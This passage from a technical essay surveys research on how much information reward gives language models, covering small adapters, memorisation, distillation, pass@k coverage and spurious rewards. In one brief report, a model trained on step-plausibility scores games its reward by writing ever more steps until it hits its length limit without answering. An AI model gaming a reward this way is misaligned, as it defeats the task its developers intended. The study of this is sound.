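Language models can learn from the results of their actions in a similar way. Developers often train a language agent to use websites or software tools by having it copy an expert's actions, so the training doesn't include the results of other actions the agent might take. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), from researchers at Meta and Ohio State University, adds those results without a reward.

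At each point in an expert's demonstration, the agent proposes actions of its own, tries them and records what follows. If the expert clicked on a search filter, the agent might open the first result or change the query instead, and record the page that each action produced. The model can train on these records in two ways. In the first, it learns to predict the next page from the current page and the action, which makes it a text-based world model. In the second, it compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then trains on both the explanation and the expert's action.

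Across eight environments, including online shopping, travel planning and simulated household tasks, the two methods raised success rates by nearly 10 percentage points on average over copying the expert alone. In environments that could supply a reward, RL then improved the agents further. After RL, agents that had first learned from their own actions scored up to about 6 points higher than those that had only copied the expert.

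Unlike the prediction method, the explanation method uses a judgement of success in the extra data, since it assumes at every step that the expert chose better than the agent. Each comparison marks one of several actions as best, much as a reward would. Both methods rely on demonstrations that somebody selected because they worked. In LeCun's analogy, this help is the icing (supervised learning) rather than the cherry (reinforcement learning), because people supplied the right actions. The agent learned what the wrong actions do from its own experience.

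## How much information reward writes into a language model

The earlier counts of bits give an upper limit on how much a language model can learn from reward, but the model may learn much less. To test this, some researchers reduce the number of weights that training can change and check whether the model still learns. Others measure how much information a trained model has stored about its training data.

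### Training with a small adapter

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article of September 2025 by John Schulman and others at that AI company, takes the first approach. It uses LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter. The adapter's rank is the number of rows in $A$, which equals the number of columns in $B$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192.

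Schulman expected a rank-1 adapter to be enough for policy gradients. Policy gradient methods multiply each rollout's update by its advantage, or how much better the rollout scored than expected. Everything else in the update comes from the model's own text, so a right-or-wrong score adds about one bit per rollout, regardless of model size. Like the earlier bound, this limit may not apply to agents that also learn from their observations.

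His team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. The rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million weights, and earlier work had found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, so the adapter can hold nearly 20 times as much information as the rewards could supply. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with RL directly after pretraining, the same calculation shows that rewards could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

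In the experiments, the rank-1 adapter matched full training, in which every weight can change, on MATH and on a set of grade-school problems. The team tried many learning rates for each, so a poorly chosen rate for one of them doesn't explain the match. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, the small adapters fell behind. The lower the rank, the sooner learning slowed, as one would expect if the adapters were running out of capacity.

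In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found much the same after training Alibaba's Qwen3 8B by RL on 5,399 very hard maths problems. Accuracy reached 79.3% with a rank-1 adapter and 77.3% with either a rank-32 adapter or full training. These figures come from single runs, and full training varied between 64% and 78% over three runs, so the differences mean little.

At rank 128, however, accuracy collapsed to 4.7%. This adapter has more than a hundred times as many weights as the rank-1 adapter, so a lack of capacity can't be the cause. Schulman's team did not see this collapse with the same model and rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to differences in batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. An adapter can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to how much information reward supplies.

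The success of rank-1 adapters is also limited evidence of how many bits a model learns from each rollout. If an adapter has room for 20 times more information than the rewards could supply, its success is compatible with either one bit per rollout or ten.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed nearly all of the spare room. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix by

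$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ into simple patterns, and TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix that mixes these patterns. Training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, and all the layers can share them, so the whole model may have as few as one trained number. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

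Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems. They used GRPO, a policy gradient RL method that draws several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With four answers per problem and three passes through the data, the model received 90,000 rewards. These rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what the 13 numbers could hold.

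With 13 trained parameters, the model scored 91% after RL and 83% after SFT. With 120, it scored 95% after RL and 84% after SFT. Across the experiments, SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well as RL.

The paper gives two different scores for the model before training, so it is unclear how much the model improved. The text says 76%, which would mean RL with 13 numbers added 15 percentage points. But the results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one with 3 billion weights. If 88.2% is right, RL added only about 3 points and SFT lowered the score by 5. The table's figure comes from another team's paper, so different testing conditions might explain some of the discrepancy. RL's 8-point lead over SFT doesn't depend on the baseline.

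Harder problems leave more room for improvement. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the same model by RL on 8,523 difficult problems and tested it on six benchmarks, including the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
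| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen numbers produced two-thirds of the average gain from full training. The exact share is uncertain because the first and last rows again come from the other team, but only a large difference in testing could explain a rise of 10 points.

Morris and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the relevance of its bits, as Beren Millidge did in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). SFT trains the model to reproduce an example solution's phrasing and layout as well as its arithmetic. In RL, a phrase that doesn't affect correctness appears in successful and failed attempts alike, so its effect on the weights tends to cancel out.

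The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the two methods also learned from different text. SFT used solutions from the dataset, whereas RL used the model's own attempts, which were already in its style. A fairer test would also use SFT to train 13 numbers on the model's own successful attempts.

The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve these problems and that RL mainly changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer. They tested only mathematics, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

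### Measuring what the weights store

An adapter's size limits what it can store, but doesn't show how much it has stored. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this directly. If a secret $s$ is one of $N$ equally likely codes, a model that knows nothing about it needs at least $\log_2 N$ bits on average to encode it. A model that gives the right code a probability of $p(s)$ needs $-\log_2 p(s)$ bits. The number of stored bits is the saving,

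$$m(s) = \max\big(0,\; \log_2 N + \log_2 p(s)\big)$$

Tan and colleagues first measured how much an adapter can hold by training adapters to memorise random token sequences. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight, which supports Schulman's assumption of 2.

Tan and colleagues then trained the same kind of adapter on three-digit addition, once with SFT and once with GRPO. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, already answered 77% of the sums correctly. After three passes through 2,000 problems, both methods brought it to about 94%. They measured how many fewer bits each trained model needed to encode the answers it had trained on than answers to new problems. They also trained control models on other sums, to correct for differences in difficulty between the two sets.

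After this correction, the models trained with SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to their training examples, and those trained with GRPO about 57. The ratio of roughly three to one is imprecise, because there were only three runs of each kind and the SFT controls varied by 36 bits. These figures measure only memorisation of particular examples and exclude what the models learned about addition in general, since that helps equally with new sums.

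Tan and colleagues also planted secrets in a second task, in which the model read personnel records and answered questions about them, such as what an employee's ID number was. The answers to some questions were codes that weren't in the records, so the model could answer them only by memorising the codes during training. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on the ordinary questions. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in a set of eight-digit codes, while GRPO stored none of either.

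GRPO can reward a code only if the model writes it. The model never produced any of the eight-digit codes. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, between 0 and 10 of the 1,536 answers GRPO sampled were right.

A shortage of bits can't fully explain why the model failed to learn the codes that it did guess. A two-digit code contains 6.6 bits, and one rewarded guess reveals all of them, so a learner that wrote down its successful answers would have known the code. GRPO changed the weights only slightly after each success. The code that the model guessed ten times became 0.48 bits easier to encode, compared with 0.10 bits for codes it never guessed. Neither change counts as storage, because the model started out worse than a uniform guess and was still worse at the end. The SFT runs also used ten times GRPO's learning rate, which probably widened the gap between the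 two methods.

GRPO did store information about the sums because the model was already getting most of them right. Each time the model samples the correct answer and receives a reward, the update makes that entire answer more likely. The limit of one bit per reward doesn't prevent this, because an answer that the model gives 77% of the time has only 0.38 bits of surprise left to remove, and a few rewards can easily supply that much information. A two-digit code that the model has almost never written has more than 6 bits left, and most attempts only rule out one wrong guess.

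### Changed weights and forgetting

Tan and colleagues connect their results with two other findings about RL. Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that RL changes only a small subnetwork of a language model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* that a model that learns a new task by RL forgets less of what it could already do than one that learns the task from fixed examples.

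Both findings are consistent with a small update, but the number of changed weights doesn't measure how much information the update contains. TinyLoRA can change almost every weight in the matrices it adapts, yet 208 bits specify the entire change. A million freely chosen weights are a tiny part of a large model but could hold about 2 million bits.

Weights can also change without gaining any useful information. *On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu and others, Thinking Machines, October 2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers. These answers contain nothing new to the model, so on average there is nothing to correct. But each batch differs slightly from the average by chance, and the model drifted towards these random differences. It became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

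RL is partly protected from this kind of drift because it samples new answers from the current model and changes their probabilities according to reward. This may be one reason models forget less under RL. Later fine-tuning can still weaken what a model learned through RL. Qwen3-8B's developers had used RL to improve its instruction following. When Lu's team fine-tuned the model on Thinking Machines' internal documents, its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%.

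### A score for every token

If policy gradients learn slowly because each rollout brings only one verdict, a score for every token should make learning faster. On-policy distillation tests this. The model that is learning, the student, writes an answer, and a second model, the teacher, reads it and scores each token by

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

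where $x_t$ is the token and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. The score is negative if the teacher considers the token less likely than the student does. Training then proceeds as in RL, with these scores in place of the reward.

The scores can show where an answer went wrong. Lu's team gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave the worst scores to tokens that began a wrong line of thought, and didn't penalise the final answer because it followed from the earlier mistakes.

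To compare the two signals, the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL on maths problems, then used the resulting model as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, whereas RL had taken 70. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall because it also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

This speed-up doesn't count the computing used by the RL run that produced the teacher. The teacher differed from the student only because of the rewards in that run, so its scores can't contain more information about which answers are right than those rewards did. RL had to find out which changes in approach led to success, and this took most of its attempts. Distillation could pass on the result without repeating the search. Lu's team concludes that RL uses most of its computing to find a good strategy and little to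 write it into the weights.

The strategy also seems fairly general. Distilling the teacher using a single calculus problem, with 20 updates of 256 attempts each, still brought the student close to the teacher's AIME score. One problem can't contain the solutions to a whole competition, so the student must have learned mainly how to approach problems.

A stronger teacher can supply information that the student's own rewards never did. Lu's article cites figures from the Qwen team in which RL raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with 1,800 hours. The additional knowledge came from the teacher's own training, so the comparison is useful to a developer who already has a good teacher, but less useful for judging how efficient the two signals are. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large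 Language Models* (2026) treats Lu's results as independent confirmation that the method is efficient, but it also reports that a higher-scoring teacher isn't always enough. The teacher must also reason in a way compatible with the student's and have abilities that the student hasn't already encountered in training.

An earlier version of the student can also be the teacher. Lu's team used the original Qwen3-8B to restore what a copy had forgotten while training on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat. The copy's instruction-following score had fallen from 85% to 79%, and distillation raised it to 83%. Its score on the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%. The original model had never seen the documents, so it can't have taught the copy what was in them. Distillation probably helped the copy use what it had already learned.

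A model could teach itself if the copy acting as teacher receives extra text. Suppose a model writes a program that crashes, and the computer prints the line number and the cause. A copy that has read this error message can give low scores to the tokens that caused the crash. The two copies have identical weights, so the extra information comes from the message. At 3 bits per token, a 20-token message supplies about 60 bits, while a pass/fail verdict supplies at most one. The training procedure looks like RL, but most of what the model learns comes from an observation, the error message.

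### More bits in the reward

If a score for every token supplies more information than a final verdict, it might require a larger adapter. Gernitis tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report. He trained the model on MATH with a verdict on the final answer, a score for each reasoning step, or a teacher's score for each token. For each reward, he compared adapters of five ranks with full training.

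Rank 1 did about as well as full training in every case. With final verdicts, for example, rank 1 averaged 55.0% and full training 55.3%. Gernitis concludes that the amount of information in the reward doesn't determine how large an adapter has to be. The evidence is thin, since each run had only 1,600 rollouts and each test used 100 problems. The token scores may also have contained much less new information than their number suggests, as an RL-trained teacher's scores do. With so few rollouts or so little new information, even the rank-1 adapter might never have reached its capacity.

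His results do show that a more detailed reward can be worse. Token scores raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 43%, while simple verdicts raised it to about 52%, because the token scores measured resemblance to the teacher rather than correctness. Step scores raised accuracy to about 48% before it fell to zero. A separate network scored how plausible each step looked, without access to the right answer. The training algorithm added up these scores, so the model could increase its reward by writing more steps, and it eventually used up its entire length limit without giving an answer. The simulated arm that learned to avoid the box had a similar problem.

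### A small update and a large effect

A 26-byte adapter could store about thirty two-digit codes, which would help a model answer thirty questions. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, an update of the same size raised the model's score on the AIME from 3.3% to 16.0%. Unlike a stored code, a number shared by every layer can affect every answer the model gives.

As with the door robot's reward, how much a small update achieves depends on what the model has already learned. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best performance. Kazakov and Javat trained two other models of 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Apertus, on the problems that Qwen3 had learned to solve. Both ended below 4%, whichever adapter they used. Pretraining used about 15 trillion tokens for each of these two models and 36 trillion for Qwen3, although the models also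 differ in design and in the text they learned from.

These measurements support LeCun's claim that reward supplies only a small part of the information in a model, at least for language models trained on final verdicts. But they aren't evidence that reward contributes little to what the model can do. The same small number of bits might give a model a new way of solving problems or make it consistently use a method that it previously used once in a hundred attempts. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to give the original model many attempts at each problem and see whether it ever succeeds.

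## Whether reward adds new abilities, and whether it must come last

Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared language models before and after RL with right-or-wrong rewards, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and interpreting diagrams. For mathematics, RL had started directly from a pretrained model, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the models without RL, known as base models, caught up and usually solved more problems.

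In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

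First-attempt accuracy rose throughout, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, another Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23 before RL and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, the numbers were 23 and 20, and only one of the 20 was new.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@$k$, the probability that it solves the problem at least once in $k$ attempts, is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts but B in only 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%, because the base model almost always solves both problems within 256 attempts and the RL-trained model usually solves only A. The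 base model has the higher average from 14 attempts onward.

RL can have this effect because it gets far more successes from A than from B. With eight attempts per problem, as in Yue and colleagues' experiment, a model with a 2% pass rate on B fails all eight about 85% of the time. Because GRPO scores answers relative to one another, eight failures produce no update. But the updates from A change weights that the model also uses for B.

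*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loss of variety. Rewarding an answer that is already likely concentrates the model's probability further, while rewarding an unlikely answer spreads it out. A model that is fairly good at a task gives its correct answers high probability, so on balance training makes its answers less varied. Rounding makes this worse in some training software. Many RL algorithms limit how much a token's probability can grow in one update. Calculations with 16-bit numbers overestimate that growth on average, so promising but unlikely tokens reach the limit too soon. When Petrenko and colleagues changed the algorithms to maintain variety, their models performed better and could still learn well in new environments afterwards. At least part of the narrowing therefore comes from particular algorithms, and engineers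 can reduce it.

A loss of variety explains only part of the result, however. When Yue and colleagues made the RL-trained model sample more randomly, until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$.

### What success in many attempts means

The first objection to pass@k is that a model may guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and 256 guesses among 50 plausible numbers almost always would. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For each model, they checked 25 grade-school problems that it answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid solution to 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's. On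 the AIME, they found one for five of the base model's six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and four of the RL-trained model's six. The programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

Another objection is that no sharp line separates what a model can do from what it can't. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Researchers stop at 256 or 1,024 attempts for practical reasons. People also usually want one answer to a question, and 256 answers are useful only if they have a reliable way to find the right one. Raising a pass rate from 2% to 90% can make a useless assistant useful, even if nothing in its answers is new.

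Still, the result is evidence against the idea that RL taught these models many new ways to reason. In the same tests, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so the benchmark left room for improvement that these RL runs did not achieve. Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining both helps and limits RL. There are far too many possible texts for a model to search at random, so it needs pretraining to find any successes. But the model then mostly samples answers that pretraining already made likely, so RL has little chance to reward others.

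### Problems gained and problems lost

Later work finds the same crossover, but the base model's advantage looks smaller. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports results on 120 AIME problems for two base models and their RL-trained versions. In the first pair, RL raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, while pass@256 went from 61.6% to 61.4%. In the second, pass@1 rose from 19.8% to 28.3%, and pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 66.8%. The declines at 256 attempts equal less than one problem in the first pair and about two in the second.

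The same paper also tests hybrids, in which the RL-trained model's choices replace the base model's at a small number of points in an answer. The hybrids' pass@1 was within about a point of the RL-trained models', and their pass@256, at 67.5% and 72.5%, was higher than that of either the base or the RL-trained models. So most of the benefit of RL lay in relatively few decisions, which fits the evidence that a very small adapter can store it. The result also suggests that the loss of coverage came largely from other changes that RL made.

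The total number of problems a model solves can stay the same after RL even if it gains some problems and loses others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems and reports that RL made some previously unsolved problems solvable, while a larger number of previously solved problems went unsolved. Chance could account for some of this. A problem with a constant pass rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next.

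A second experiment in that paper is harder to explain by chance. When training used only problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's. The more often the model already solved the training problems, the more pass@256 could decline. When all eight attempts fail, training can only make those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for alternatives. RL can therefore enlarge the set of problems a model solves, but many updates in ordinary training come from problems it already solves, and these can undo the gain.

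ProRL, the best-known contrary result from 2025, claims that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". Its successes included synthetic reasoning tasks on which the base models did badly. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, mostly tested standard mathematics and programming, which are common in pretraining data. To test whether the choice of task explains the disagreement, researchers need tasks for which they control the model's earlier exposure.

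### Combining known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model invented functions that transform strings of letters. A function might reverse a string or double each letter. The model first learned the functions separately, and RL then taught it to apply one function to the result of another. The model succeeded with pairs it hadn't practised and with chains of more than two functions. The skill also transferred to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

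This is strong evidence that RL can add an ability, if combining two known steps counts as a new ability. The model already knew the functions before RL, and it learned from reward to use them together.

*Select and Improve* (2026) finds a limit to this. Its models had to solve several small algebra problems in a row, using each result in the next problem. When supervised training had included some two-problem chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five, but when it had covered only single problems, RL on the longer chains brought no improvement. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' model sometimes combined steps by chance before RL, which gave RL successes to reinforce, while the algebra model almost never did.

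For a model to learn to combine skills, the reward also has to depend on combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by RL on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but mostly failed at problems that needed two of them together. Training had excluded such problems, so the models were never rewarded for combining the skills. They also scored close to zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that RL on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but RL on separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

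Agents that use tools show a similar pattern on a small scale. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests a model with 7 billion weights that can search a collection of paragraphs. RL did not expand the range of problems the model could solve by reasoning alone. When the result of one search determined what to search for next, RL slightly expanded the range of problems it could solve, while SFT on expert examples of the same problems reduced it. Training used only 200 problems, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

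### Choosing what the model has seen

The most informative experiments start from a model whose entire training history is known. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models of 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. Each problem is a network of quantities that depend on one another, and its difficulty is the number of operations needed to reach the answer. The same network can be written as a story about animals in zoos, teachers in schools or films at festivals. A computer checked every step of each solution as well as the answer, so lucky guesses did not count as correct.

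In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the pretrained model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran RL on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, regardless of the difficulty of the problems used for RL. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on standard tests. On harder problems, the result did depend on that difficulty, as the coverage theorems would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20. The reward hardly rose during training on problems with 7 to 10 operations, which the model could already solve, or on those with 17 to 20, which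 it almost never solved.

Much of the disagreement about whether RL adds "new" abilities may come from whether people measure single operations or whole problems. Suppose a model gets each operation right 60% of the time. It solves a 12-operation problem about once in 460 attempts and an 18-operation problem about once in 10,000, so with 128 attempts it has a 24% chance of solving the first and a 1% chance of solving the second. If RL on 12-operation problems raises its reliability to 95% per operation, it will solve the 18-operation problem in 40% of attempts. It is then correct to say both that RL only improved a skill the model already had and that the model can now solve problems it almost never solved before.

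### How much prior exposure is enough

Zhang and colleagues next varied the pretraining data. One kind of story, context A, appeared at every difficulty from 2 to 20 operations. Another, context B, appeared only in two-operation problems, the simplest kind, and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. RL then used equal amounts of A and B at all difficulties.

RL failed to teach the model to solve context B problems after 0% or 0.1% exposure to context B, but succeeded after 1% exposure, even on problems with 20 operations. Pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model had already learned to build long solutions in context A, and it needed only the basic vocabulary of B to apply that skill there.

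Here, 1% of pretraining is about 100 million tokens, on a topic with simple grammar and a tiny vocabulary, and the 0.1% that was not enough is about 10 million. The threshold also depends on what the examples contain. In another experiment, context B was again 0.1% of pretraining but covered all difficulties, and the model improved substantially on B even when RL used only context A. So 1% is not a general rule for how much text about a subject a language model must be trained on before RL can help.

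The share of relevant problems in RL also mattered. For a model with 1% exposure to simple B problems, RL produced little transfer when 0% or 1% of its problems came from B. When 10% did, pass@128 on context B rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little more. Training entirely on B left performance on A stable.

RL also helped most when pretraining had prepared the model only partly. When a fifth of the pretraining data came from the hardest problems in its range, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by over 22 points. With more of these problems in pretraining, the final model was better still, but RL contributed less of the improvement. How much reward improves the score therefore depends heavily on what the model has already learned from prediction.

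The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar view as the current consensus: RL mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The controlled evidence for this comes from very small models and artificial arithmetic. Large language models are trained on text about nearly everything, so the edge of their competence is harder to locate. Zhang and colleagues still recommend a practical method, which is to choose problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves on some of many attempts, and to choose again as it improves.

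### When the reward contains no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the reward for correct answers with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, and measured its improvement on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward for an answer | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
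|---|---|
| Correct | 29.1 |
| Matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Assigned at random | 21.4 |
| Uses the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it. The 21-point gain must have come from what was already in the model or from the training algorithm. The table doesn't show that correct rewards contributed only the remaining 8 points, since they might have produced the same change by indicating which answers were right.

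One explanation is that the model learned in pretraining to often solve problems by writing a computer program in its answer, although it can't run the program. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training with meaningless rewards raised the share of such answers from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose with it. Writing code works well for this model, so it improved by using an existing method more often.

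Random rewards can favour one method over another because of clipping, according to *Spurious Rewards*. Clipping is GRPO's limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose an update can raise or lower a probability by at most a fifth of its current value. A token at 2% can then rise only to 2.4%. A token at 90% would have an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so only its lower limit of 72% has any effect. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the downward pushes for tokens that are already likely, so the model's existing habits grow stronger.

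Other researchers suspect data contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives this explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that meaningless rewards activate memorised answers, and identifies layers of the network that seem to be involved. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. This assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain, since a model that starts using a better method would also get such questions right.

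*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data that don't appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. This supports an explanation based on the algorithm, though clean training data can't rule out leaked test questions. The algorithm and the leaks could both contribute, because training can strengthen memorised answers along with the model's other habits.

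Shao and colleagues report that meaningless rewards that improve Qwen models often don't improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2. Many other studies train Qwen models on mathematics, including the one in which 13 trained numbers were enough. Unless such a study includes a comparison run with random rewards, a large improvement is weak evidence that the model learned much from the reward.

### A reward for predicting text

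In all these experiments, reward came after pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied reward to text prediction itself. Its first figure shows LeCun's cake, with its single cherry, beside a "cherry cake" that represents the paper's method, RPT.

In RPT, the model reads the beginning of a text, writes a chain of thought and then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the actual continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. For example, after "Electric force grows with charge", the model might consider several continuations before it predicts "size". Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, so any text can supply rewards.

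Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) started with a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and trained it on 4,428 competition problems and their solutions, using only tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. RPT correctly predicted 45.1% of the easiest group of test tokens, compared with 41.6% for ordinary prediction, and 23.8% of the hardest group, compared with 20.4%. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

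These gains are small for the amount of computing involved. The model wrote about 2 million chains of thought over 1,000 updates, each using 256 positions in a text and eight attempts per position. If each chain had 1,000 tokens, the model wrote 8,000 tokens for every position it learned from. The right-or-wrong reward for each attempt carried at most one bit of information and, by the data-processing inequality, can't on average carry more than the correct token itself.

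Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the same text. That lowered the model's accuracy on a set of reasoning questions from 51.2% to 10.7%, while RPT raised it to 56.3%. The comparison doesn't control for compute. It also favors RPT because the solutions in the data contain no long chains of thought, so next-token training on them probably taught the model to stop reasoning at length.

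### A reward for useful thoughts

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought according to how much it helps:

$$r = \log \frac{p(x \mid h, c)}{\bar{p}(x \mid h)}$$

Here $x$ is the next token in the text, $h$ is the text before it and $c$ is the thought. The top of the fraction is the probability the model assigns to $x$ after producing the thought. The bottom is the probability that a slightly older, averaged copy of the model assigns to $x$ without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of "blue" from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is one bit. A thought that makes the right token less likely gets a negative reward. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the same loss that ordinary pretraining minimises.

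RLP's reward is more informative than RPT's. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 20%, RPT will usually give it a reward of 0, because the model will probably still sample a wrong token. RLP gives it a reward of more than four bits. RLP also doesn't need a second model to select difficult tokens.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a billion tokens of input and gave another copy ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. Every version then received the same SFT and RL.

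| Version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Average score | Average after the same SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| More next-token prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

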